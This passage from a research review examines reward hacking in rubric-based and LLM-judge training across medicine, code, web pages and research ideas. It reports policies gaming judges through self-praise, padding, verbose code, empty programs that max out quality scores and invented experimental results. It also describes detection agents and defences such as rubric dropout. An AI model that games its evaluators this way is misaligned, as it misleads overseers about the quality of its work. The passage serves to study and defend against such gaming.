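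| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The objection is therefore strong in science, where the verdict depended almost entirely on the choice of judge. In medicine, both judges' verdicts and the physicians' criteria support the same conclusion, so there is better reason to think the answers really became worse.

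### How a sum hides a missing decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion. In a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for a missed decision, as answer A's remarks on acidosis made up for the missing dose. Before training the model, the team tested for this incentive by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

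They then changed how the criteria combine without changing their wording. In one version, they grouped related criteria, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. If the dose and the reason for partial correction were in one group, neither answer in the bicarbonate example would earn any of those nine points. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

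| Reward | Score on held-out physician criteria |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Groups that must hold together | 34.9 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss. Limiting the length made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so padding alone doesn't explain the decline. The remaining loss is consistent with omission, since even the better rewards give credit for extra material and seldom penalize it. A KL penalty restored the score only when it was strong enough to keep the policy from learning much, which resembles the 2022 result.

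*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds two things to the rubric score: an independent overall mark, which could catch problems that no criterion covers, and programs that check exact requirements such as length. Policies trained this way improved on all five benchmarks of writing and instruction following, but the team did not test for the reversal found in medicine. They also reduced the weight of the overall mark during training, so it counted least near the end, when exploitation is usually worst.

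### Planting a bias to watch it spread

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so the start of exploitation is hard to date. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they plant the bias themselves. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and the reward is

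$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track the clean score separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of HealthBench conversations. The features were particular words, a fixed format, a tone of good wishes, and praise for the answer itself. Six of the eight runs ended in exploitation. The team considered exploitation to have started once the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

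| Dataset | Planted feature | Start of exploitation (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a good answer by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor answers. Within each dataset, exploitation started later when the ratio was lower. This makes sense because answers with a feature that usually accompanies bad work tend to have lower clean scores, which offset part of the bonus. For example, if self-praising answers score 0.2 lower on the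 rubric, the bonus of 0.5 leaves them only 0.3 ahead. The pattern doesn't hold perfectly across datasets, and there were only six runs.

Once exploitation began, the share of answers containing each feature rose, for most features, by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, apparently because it was harder for the model to produce. Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast the format spread.

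The bonus for self-praise lowered HealthBench scores the most. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training on the clean reward raised this to 47.4. The model scored 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 44.4 and 43.2 with the bonuses for words and tone. Because self-praise started late, a developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed the worst case.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation without seeing the clean scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is and then narrows down when it began. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. A simpler monitor, which read a fixed sample of answers one step at a time, missed the exploitation in three runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't measure false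 alarms. A real bias may be harder to find than a planted one that adds the same large bonus every time.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can perfect a shortcut because the same criteria reward it at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by hiding a random part of each rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, and changing which criteria are hidden at every step. All answers to the same prompt in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

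On average, hiding criteria doesn't change which answers training favors, but it adds noise, which affects narrow advantages most. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points. The first lead is either 0 or 4, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second lead's is 1. Noisier rewards should slow learning, so shortcuts that satisfy one criterion should spread more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

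The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the grader to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reference score on two benchmarks outside the training data. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medicine without dropout, its reference score on one benchmark peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the grader's score on the same benchmark climbed to 72%.

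| 8-billion-parameter model | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% hidden | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The peaks were nearly the same, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. It is most useful to developers who can't afford a strong judge to detect the peak. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than using the full rubric, probably because too few criteria remained at each step. The team made only one run per setting.

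Late in training with the full rubric, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. With dropout, the answers stayed more varied, and the gains were largest on criteria for substance, such as comparing findings or taking the patient's circumstances into account.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice in different words, which makes dropout less effective. If each of two such criteria has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time, and the rest of the time the shortcut still earns reward. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which further improved the reference score in both subjects and at all three sizes. But dropout can't add a criterion the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) attacks the rubric to find defects and repairs them before training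 begins.

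## Code quality: judging what tests do not measure

Unlike stories and medical advice, code can be tested by running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. The best models now pass most of these tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, reports that by September 2026 the leading system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs.

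A program can pass every test and still be hard to read or change. Two bug fixes may both pass even though one repairs the cause and the other only suppresses the error message. Kadam cites a benchmark, SlopCodeBench, on which coding agents wrote code 2.3 times as verbose as that in 473 open-source Python projects. Tests also can't show whether a web page looks good, and they may not match what the user wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a task whose entire instruction was "do-while loop" but whose tests also required other features. Another test accepted only a misspelled message. Policies also learn to cheat the tests, for example by looking up the published fix.

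The Qwen team rates reward signals by three properties. A scalable signal can be produced in the volume that training needs, a faithful one reflects what the user wanted, and a robust one stays accurate when a policy optimizes against it. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Expert review is faithful and robust but far too slow. The team considers language-model judges scalable and faithful but not robust, though its own work on web pages raises doubts about their faithfulness.

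### A checklist for each web page

The team's first judge for web pages is static, meaning it never operates the page. It receives screenshots, the source code, the user's request and a checklist written for that request. The checklists have 25.9 items on average, and the judge scores each item from 0 to 10. About 38% of the items concern functions, such as whether a form works, and 19% concern content. The rest cover visual design, layout, ease of use and technical points. Checklists also helped human annotators agree, partly by making them less likely to favor pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

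The Qwen team compared two versions of the judge with people on 671 tasks and eight models.

| Measure | Qwen3.7-Plus as judge | Qwen3.6-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with people's ordering of the eight models | 0.810 | 0.905 |
| Pairs of models in the same order as people put them | 24 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Agreement with people on single comparisons | 40–41% | 34–36% |

The middle row follows from Kendall's tau, a second correlation the team reports. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

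The high correlations and the low agreement can both be correct because a ranking of models averages over hundreds of pages. A judge that prefers the better model's page in only 55% of tasks, with independent errors, will still rank that model first more than 99% of the time over 671 tasks.

Ties, rather than averaging, probably explain why agreement is below 50%, the rate a coin flip would achieve if every comparison had a winner. The team doesn't explain how it counted ties. If people called 40% of comparisons ties and the judge never did, the judge could match people on 60% of the rest and still agree with them on only 36% overall.

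Judging is also easier when ranking models than when training one, because in training the judge has to distinguish between pages that the same policy wrote for the same request, and these usually differ less than pages from different models. Qwen3.6-Max ranked the models better but agreed with people less often on single comparisons, so which judge looks better depends on the measure. The difference in rank correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only eight models.

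The two judges ordered at least 27 of the 28 pairs of models the same way, and stricter instructions lowered the scores without changing the order. The team takes this as a sign of robustness, but two models from the same developer can share a bias that their agreement would not reveal. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel over a long training run, a shared bias pushes the policy in the same direction at every step.

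### Longer code for a higher score

When the Qwen team trained policies with static judges, the policies exploited the judges' bias toward longer code. They wrote more and more CSS, which controls a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which controls its behavior, and the extra code raised the judges' scores.

A static judge is vulnerable to this because screenshots can't show whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad email address. The judge's instructions were to verify such behavior by reading the code. Code that seems to handle the form can therefore earn credit even if it never runs, and a longer program contains more code that looks like evidence of working features. The stricter instructions included a warning that having code for a feature doesn't prove that it works, but the judge still couldn't see whether the feature worked.

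Length is hard to rule out as a cause of high scores elsewhere too. Kadam points out that judges usually prefer longer answers and that GRPO can itself lengthen answers, especially incorrect ones. The review found no study of code that controlled for this. In the Qwen comparison, length stayed stable when the team replaced the static judge with one that operates the page, which is some evidence that the judge matters.

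### Operating the page in a browser

The interactive judge works in four steps:

1. Software opens the page and records its elements, its current state and the keys it responds to. The system also draws up checklists of critical and detailed requirements.
2. A planning model writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form, scrolling or pressing a key.
3. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, performs the actions and records the screen, changes to the page's structure and any error messages.
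4. A judge model scores frames from the recording against the checklist, with the source code alongside.

Planning every action in advance takes less computation than having an agent decide after each click, and it avoids errors that build up from step to step. But the planner can't react if a pop-up covers the next button. The score also depends on which features the plan exercises. When the Qwen team showed the planner the checklist, the ratings of both tested models rose by about 15 points on a chess-style scale, perhaps because the actions reached features that the recording would otherwise have missed.

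Longer code no longer earns a higher score, because unused JavaScript doesn't change the recording, and a menu gets credit for opening only if it opens. The judge still receives the source code, so a weaker incentive to write impressive code remains. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with the interactive judge reached higher test scores than those trained with either of two static judges.

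The best evidence of real improvement comes from a gentler form of training. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages per request, the interactive judge selected among them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selected pages. Its score in an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. On an automated benchmark that uses the interactive judge, its rating rose from 1,509 to 1,545, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons against the earlier version. Rescoring the same recordings moved ratings by a standard deviation of roughly 9 to 11 points, so the 36-point gain is larger than the judge's noise. But because the judge also selected the training pages, this gain is close to a gain in proxy score, and the human evaluation is the more independent test.

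Choosing the best of four answers is only about 0.6 nats of optimization. The human evaluation therefore shows that the judge is useful under light optimization, but not that it would stay reliable through a long reinforcement learning run. The team doesn't report the same fine-tuning with pages chosen at random or by a static judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having the judge operate the page.

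### Learning from users' reactions

For everyday coding work, the Qwen team argues against training a reward model on user feedback. Users want very different things and often don't say what they want. A reward model reduces those wishes to one fixed approximation, and a stronger policy will find its errors. The team prefers to train the policy directly on users' reactions.

The reactions came from senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. They rarely gave ratings, but their next message often showed what they thought of the last answer. "No, revert it" is a rejection, while accepting a change and asking for the next feature suggests approval. A language model labeled 535,737 rounds of conversation as positive, negative or neutral, and had to quote the words that supported each label. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0%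 negative and 3.5% positive, as engineers complained when something broke but usually just moved on when it worked.

The team's training method, Span-KTO, resembles DPO in treating the policy as its own reward model. It divides a conversation into spans, each containing the assistant's response to one user request, and gives each span $S$ the implied score

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)},$$

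where $y_t$ is one token of the response, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the current policy and the starting model. Training pushes the score of an approved span above a running average and the score of a rejected span below it. The policy simply learns to imitate the neutral spans. DPO needs two answers to the same request, which users seldom provide, whereas this method can learn from a single complaint.

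A model trained to imitate all the conversations solved 54.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8%. On an internal set of software tasks, Span-KTO raised the share solved from 14.8% to 28.1%. The rejected responses were still worth training on, because even those that annoyed the user contained useful code. In a simpler method that only changed how much each response counted, ignoring rejected responses lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while reducing their weight by a fifth raised it to 44.4%.

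The policy still depends on a learned model, because a language model labels the user's reactions. But it labels past conversations only once, so the policy can't keep searching for answers that it mislabels. Some risk of overoptimization remains, since Rafailov and colleagues also found it under DPO.

These reactions are better evidence than the thumbs ratings behind ChatGPT's flattery, because many describe an observed failure, as when one engineer wrote, "I don't see the delete button on the page". Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of the complaints and misunderstood requests for 21.1%. The other categories were omissions, unrequested changes, slowness and poor communication. None of the six covers code that is hard to maintain, which an engineer may discover only months later. The benchmarks measured completed tasks, so the results don't show whether the code became more readable.

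### Evaluating a whole project

A request for an entire software project leaves most design decisions open, and checking every feature could take hundreds of tests. The Qwen team therefore used an evaluator agent, which breaks the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the program, and reports the share of items passed and an overall score.

Some early versions of the agent read the code without running it, or tested single functions and missed that the whole program failed to start. Others repaired bugs before grading the work, reused the project's own tests or excused failures. The team revised the instructions to prevent each of these mistakes. In one evaluation, the agent had to pick which of up to four versions of a project passed the most tests. Its success rate rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over four sets of instructions. A fifth set, with long lists of forbidden commands, lowered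 it to 59.6%.

An evaluator that ranks well may not filter well. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best version 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the projects that DeepSeek scored 8 or higher passed slightly more tests on average than those that Qwen scored 8 or higher (61.1% against 59.5%). Filtering matters when a developer keeps every good example for fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning depends more on ranking.

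The team fine-tuned a smaller model on 9,139 examples that an evaluator had scored 8 or higher. The model's benchmark score rose from 11.4 to 23.5, compared with 21.6 when it was trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. Training on all 19,050 unfiltered examples gave 24.8. Filtering with the evaluator made the training data more efficient, but randomly chosen examples produced most of the same gain.

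The team chose the agent's instructions by how well its scores matched hidden tests, so these results show that an agent can partly replace missing tests. They do not show whether it can judge what tests leave out. The team also expects any fixed evaluator to fall behind as the policy improves, and argues that developers must keep updating it.

### Quality rewards and empty programs

Many researchers try to measure readability and maintainability with static analyzers, programs that scan code for known faults such as unused variables or overly complex functions. The analyzers' scores are easy to exploit because a program that does nothing gets the best score. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on a standard maintainability index. In another study, a policy trained only on code quality learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments.

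The usual remedy is to make the reward depend on tests as well, but adding the two scores may not be enough. Suppose an empty program scores 0 for tests and 1 for quality, while a working but untidy one scores 1 for tests and 0.4 for quality. If quality has three times the weight of tests, the empty program gets 3 and the working one gets 2.2. If quality counts only once the tests pass, the empty program gets 0 whatever the weights. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend this second approach in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers. They would use learned preferences only for secondary qualities and, where possible, only on code that has passed its tests. A working program can still earn credit for padding or flattering comments.

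Training for quality sometimes works. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) added a quality score, computed by a program, to the reward. The resulting code was at least as correct as code from a model trained without that score, and experts who didn't know which model had written each answer judged it better.

Kadam's own experiments are less encouraging. They compare quality techniques with best-of-n, which used a similar number of model calls and picked an answer partly by its analyzer results. One technique, which returned the analyzers' complaints to the model for revision, removed more than 60% of the maintainability faults found in a single answer. Yet on all four models tested, a language-model judge rated the revised code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than the best-of-n code on a five-point scale. Reinforcement learning on combined test and analyzer results also greatly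 reduced the faults, but human raters scored its code only 0.07 points above best-of-n, well within the margin of error of 0.26. Best-of-n is harder to beat than the 2025 study's untreated model because it already selects for clean analyzer results.

### Reward models trained on code changes

A learned reward model might capture what analyzers miss. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) presents a family of such models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on more than 350,000 preference pairs. The models can score code for correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability, depending on the criterion given in the prompt. The same program can therefore score well for security and badly for readability.

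Many of the pairs came from code changes on GitHub. When a developer changes a file to make it more readable, the new version becomes the preferred answer and the old one the rejected answer. The team used classifiers to find changes that served one of the five criteria, then kept those that several language models all labeled as having a single clear purpose. A language model also wrote an instruction that both versions could answer.

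The largest Themis model chose the preferred version in 87.6% of test pairs for readability and maintainability, compared with 75.5% for the best existing reward model. Training only on correctness pairs was much less effective for judging readability. An 8-billion-parameter version trained this way scored 62.3% on readability, while the full version of that size scored 86.1%.

These figures partly measure how well the models reproduce labels collected in one particular way. About nine in ten of the readability test pairs came from the same kind of GitHub search as the training data, though from different projects and later dates. As with the Reddit stories, people wrote both versions in those pairs, so accuracy on AI-written code may be lower.

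Paul and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that contained tricks meant to fool a judge. The largest model chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time, which still leaves a policy many errors to exploit, and the smallest did little better than guessing. This test covered only correctness, and the team did not train a policy against its models, so nobody knows how easily a policy could fool the readability score.

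Only five of the studies in Kadam's review used a reward model in training to improve readability or maintainability. Kadam also notes that some training studies measured their gains with the same judge or analyzer that had supplied the training signal, and lists keeping the training signal and the evaluation independent among the open questions.

### What running the code can settle

A judge can base much of its verdict on observed behavior. It can click a button, submit a form or attack a program to see whether its defenses hold. It can also measure speed, though some methods give more consistent results than others. In one study that Kadam cites, running times varied by 12% between identical runs, while counts of processor instructions varied by 0.03%.

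You can partly judge how maintainable a program is by changing it. SlopCodeBench has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and the best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints. A reward based on later changes would be harder to earn with code that only looks tidy, but it would take much longer to compute. It would also depend on which changes the developer chose, and code that is easy for an AI agent to extend may be hard for a person to read.

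Readability still depends on judgment, and language models judge it poorly. On one benchmark in the review, their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Visual design is hard to judge too. A browser can confirm that an animation runs, but the Qwen team says its judges can't yet determine whether the animation feels natural, the layout is comfortable to read or the page seems polished.

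## Research judgment: predicting which ideas will matter

Researchers can test an idea by carrying it out, much as a judge can test a web page by operating it. But a study takes weeks or months, and it may take years to learn whether even a successful one mattered. This is too slow for training, so a value model has to score ideas before anyone has tried them.

Expert opinion of a research idea is an unreliable substitute for the outcome of the research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers independently rated research proposals. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others who had rated the same two agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

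Past research is an imperfect guide too. Published papers describe ideas that somebody thought worth pursuing, and their abstracts report the results. A policy in training proposes ideas that have no results yet, including many that no researcher would have pursued.

### Citations as a training signal

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citation counts instead of expert ratings, which they treat as the research community's collective judgment. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers, about 83% of them in physics, from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. The two papers in a pair come from the same subfield and roughly the same time, because citation counts depend heavily on field and age. The team kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count.

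The value model Scientific Judge takes the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, generates written reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. Its developers trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per pair and a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Citation counts determine the correct choice, so persuasive reasoning alone can't earn a reward during this stage. The judge can be exploited only when its verdicts are used to reward another model.

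The table gives results for the largest Qwen3 version, with 30 billion parameters. An answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
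| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any special training, about the same as the trained judge. Smaller models gained more from training. One with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its initial score was so far below chance that it had probably been choosing mostly by position. Some of its gain would then have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

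The 2025 result is the most useful because it tests the judge on papers that appeared after its training data ended. The starting model might still have been trained on some of them, so the team also looked at 194 pairs published after that model's release. Accuracy on those pairs also rose, from 69.6% to 81.4%. But the team counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, roughly 7 to 19 months after publication. The test therefore measures early reception, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers gather few citations at first.

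The main test also leaves out close comparisons. In each one it includes, the winner had at least 32 more citations than the loser and at least twice as many. Follow-up ideas to one paper, all written by the same policy, will usually be harder to tell apart.

### Attention or merit

Scientific Judge's success with peer review is some evidence that it recognizes good research, since reviewers read a paper before it has collected many citations. The evidence is limited because the test involved telling excellent submissions from terrible ones, which is much easier than ranking the ordinary ones in between. The scores came from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and the team used only the top and bottom 10% of each year's papers, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least sure. The median gap between the papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale.

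The judge may instead have learned what gets noticed, which would fit its success with online attention. It also correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on a tool for extracting information from text, and its written explanation listed the report's "brand power" among the reasons. Brand power is a sound basis for predicting citations, but it has little to do with whether an idea is good.

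Training taught the two Qwen3 judges more than how to spot famous authors and popular fields. It improved them by 8.3 to 11.8 points even on pairs that controlled for reputation or topic. In 541 of these pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. In another 245, the titles and abstracts were unusually similar in subject.

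Even two papers by the same professor can differ in citations for reasons unrelated to merit, for example because only one released a convenient tool. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project that ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, notes that this measure favors algorithms and efficiency improvements that many researchers can use. A careful negative result might earn far fewer citations even if it saves a field years of work.

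### Training a policy to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge to train a policy called Scientific Thinker. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025, the policy proposes a follow-up study in the same format. It writes eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. As in the pairwise runs of the Meta and Yale experiment, an idea's reward is the share of its rivals that it beats, so an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7.

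With this method, the judge never has to put an absolute value on an untried idea. But the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Each comparison has exactly one winner, so the average for a group of eight ideas is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are.

The team therefore compared the trained policy with its starting version on 200 other papers from the same months and 200 later ones. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which version's idea would be cited more.

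| Policy | Model supplying the reward | Win rate, papers from January–July 2025 | Win rate, papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30B | The same model before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4B | Scientific Judge | 76.5% | 76.0% |

The larger policy also became competitive with much stronger models. Its average win rate against the ideas of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3% to 54.2%, though it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. The same three models also supplied the votes.

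### Better ideas or better abstracts

Before citation training, the 4-billion-parameter judge was right on 58.1% of the main test pairs, and afterward it was right on 77.3%. Yet training against the weaker judge (second row of the table) produced between 60% and 75% of the policy's lead over an even split. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on learning from citations. It may have come from features that language models generally rate highly in an abstract, whether clear thinking or confident wording.

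Citation training added 8.5 points on the earlier papers and 12.5 on the later ones, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gain. But these gains show only that Scientific Judge is better at predicting the votes of three stronger language models, which received the same question, word for word, that the judge had answered during training. Their majority vote was right on 84.4% of the citation test. This suggests the vote is fairly reliable for published papers, but it doesn't establish how well the vote works for ideas that exist only as abstracts.

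Another problem is that some of Scientific Thinker's abstracts report results from experiments nobody had run. The model was instructed to write the kind of abstract found in a typical academic paper, and those usually report results. One sample idea proposes a new way to train reasoning models and reports that it found correct answers the original model could not reach. Another reports fewer reasoning errors in a financial system tested on live market simulations.

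The starting model's samples also contain invented results, so reinforcement learning didn't create this tendency, but it could easily strengthen it. The abstracts in the citation data reported results from completed studies, and a judge that reads only the abstract can't detect when the study is missing. Tong and colleagues don't report whether invented results became more frequent or more impressive during training.

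Only some of the voters' reasons were about the ideas themselves. For the new training method, GLM-5 argued that researchers adopt changes to a reward function faster than changes that require retraining the original model. Gemini 3 Pro favored the same proposal partly because it was "more elegant, better-branded".

The experiment therefore neither demonstrates exploitation nor rules it out. Demonstrating it would require showing that a reference score, such as ratings by researchers in the field, fell while the language models' approval rose. The team carried out none of the ideas and evaluated them mainly with language models. The training was also fairly light, at eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers, or 32,000 in total. In the Meta and Yale experiment, policies that kept training for more than a million answers learned to fool even strong judges.

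### Scoring ideas in neutral wording

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, try to separate an idea from its presentation, and they use the taste of one researcher at a time instead of the community's verdict. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. They trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each rater's scores, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter policy for that rater.

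Before the reward model sees an idea, another language model rewrites it in plain language. The rewriter has instructions to remove hype, unsupported certainty and words such as "revolutionary" without changing the scientific content. Meanwhile, a quality judge reads the original version and scores it from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is

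$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{4 - s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}},$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the reward model's score and $s_d$ is the quality judge's score on dimension $d$. Suppose an idea has a taste score of 4.5 and quality scores of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 4. The quality penalties add up to 1. If the text is 3,000 characters long, halfway between the length at which the penalty starts and the length at which it reaches its maximum of 2, it loses another point, leaving a reward of 2.5.

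The rewriter may tone down an invented result before the reward model sees it. The quality judge reads the original, so it still sees the claim and has instructions to lower the faithfulness score for it. The policy also has instructions to present expected outcomes as hypotheses, whereas Scientific Thinker was asked for a finished abstract.

The team tested the parts of this system by removing them one at a time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the language model whose ratings had trained the reward model in these runs, then compared ideas from the full and reduced versions on 76 new requests.

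| Removed from training | Comparisons won by the full version |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Reward model for taste | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

Neutral rewriting had the smallest effect. If it made no difference, the full version would still win 45 or more comparisons about 7% of the time. The test may understate the benefit, since the confident wording that the rewriting is meant to neutralize could also affect Terra's judgments. Human raters would provide better evidence.

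Removing the quality judge gave a result closer to observed exploitation. The policy then trained mainly to satisfy a model of Terra's preferences, yet Terra rejected its ideas in nine comparisons out of ten. The policy could have found errors in the reward model, or it could have lacked useful guidance that the quality judge supplies. Gu and colleagues don't report the taste scores of the policy trained without the judge or compare that policy with the starting model, either of which would help distinguish the two explanations.

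Taste scores rose during training for all three language-model raters, but the size of the increase poorly predicted how often each rater preferred the trained policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's. The score under Claude Haiku 4.5's reward model rose by 1.13 points, and Haiku preferred the trained policy's ideas in 56.6% of comparisons. Terra's score rose by half as much, but Terra preferred the trained policy's ideas in 60.5% of comparisons.

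The PhD researchers preferred ideas from their own trained policies to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. This human evidence is welcome but weak. If they had no real preference, they would still choose the trained policies' ideas in at least 36 of the 60 comparisons about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by November 2026.

### How far language models share researchers' taste

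The same project tested how well a reward model trained on one rater's judgments predicts another's. Each figure is the share of idea pairs that a reward model ranked in the same order as the PhD researcher did.

| Source of the training ratings | Accuracy for PhD researcher 1 | Accuracy for PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
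| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's ratings predicted the other's choices almost as well as the other's own ratings did. Language models' ratings were much less useful, and Haiku's predicted the second researcher's choices no better than guessing. Yet reward models trained on Gemini's and Haiku's ratings each predicted the other model's ratings with about 91% accuracy. Agreement between language models is therefore weak evidence that people would agree, which is a reason for caution about the panel that approved Scientific Thinker's ideas.

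The comparison is imperfect because the reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review, while those trained on people's ratings were not. Both PhD researchers also seem to have come from the team's own lab, so their tastes may be more alike than those of two random scientists.

### Choosing between safety proposals

Baig and colleagues tested language models directly against expert preferences. They started from 93 human-written proposals for a research fellowship at Anthropic and inferred the questions that might have motivated them. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 such questions. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

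Discussion increased agreement with researchers outside the discussion, to 68%, but only for judgments in which the researcher felt strong confidence. The final test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The team estimates that another experienced researcher would choose the same proposal in 77% of these pairs.

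The best language model, Claude Fable 5, chose it in 60%. The other models scored from about 41% upward, all within the range that guessing could produce. A score as low as 41% could be bad luck on a test this small, or it could mean that the model systematically favors what the experts disliked. In that case, using its choices as a training signal would make proposals worse by the experts' standard.

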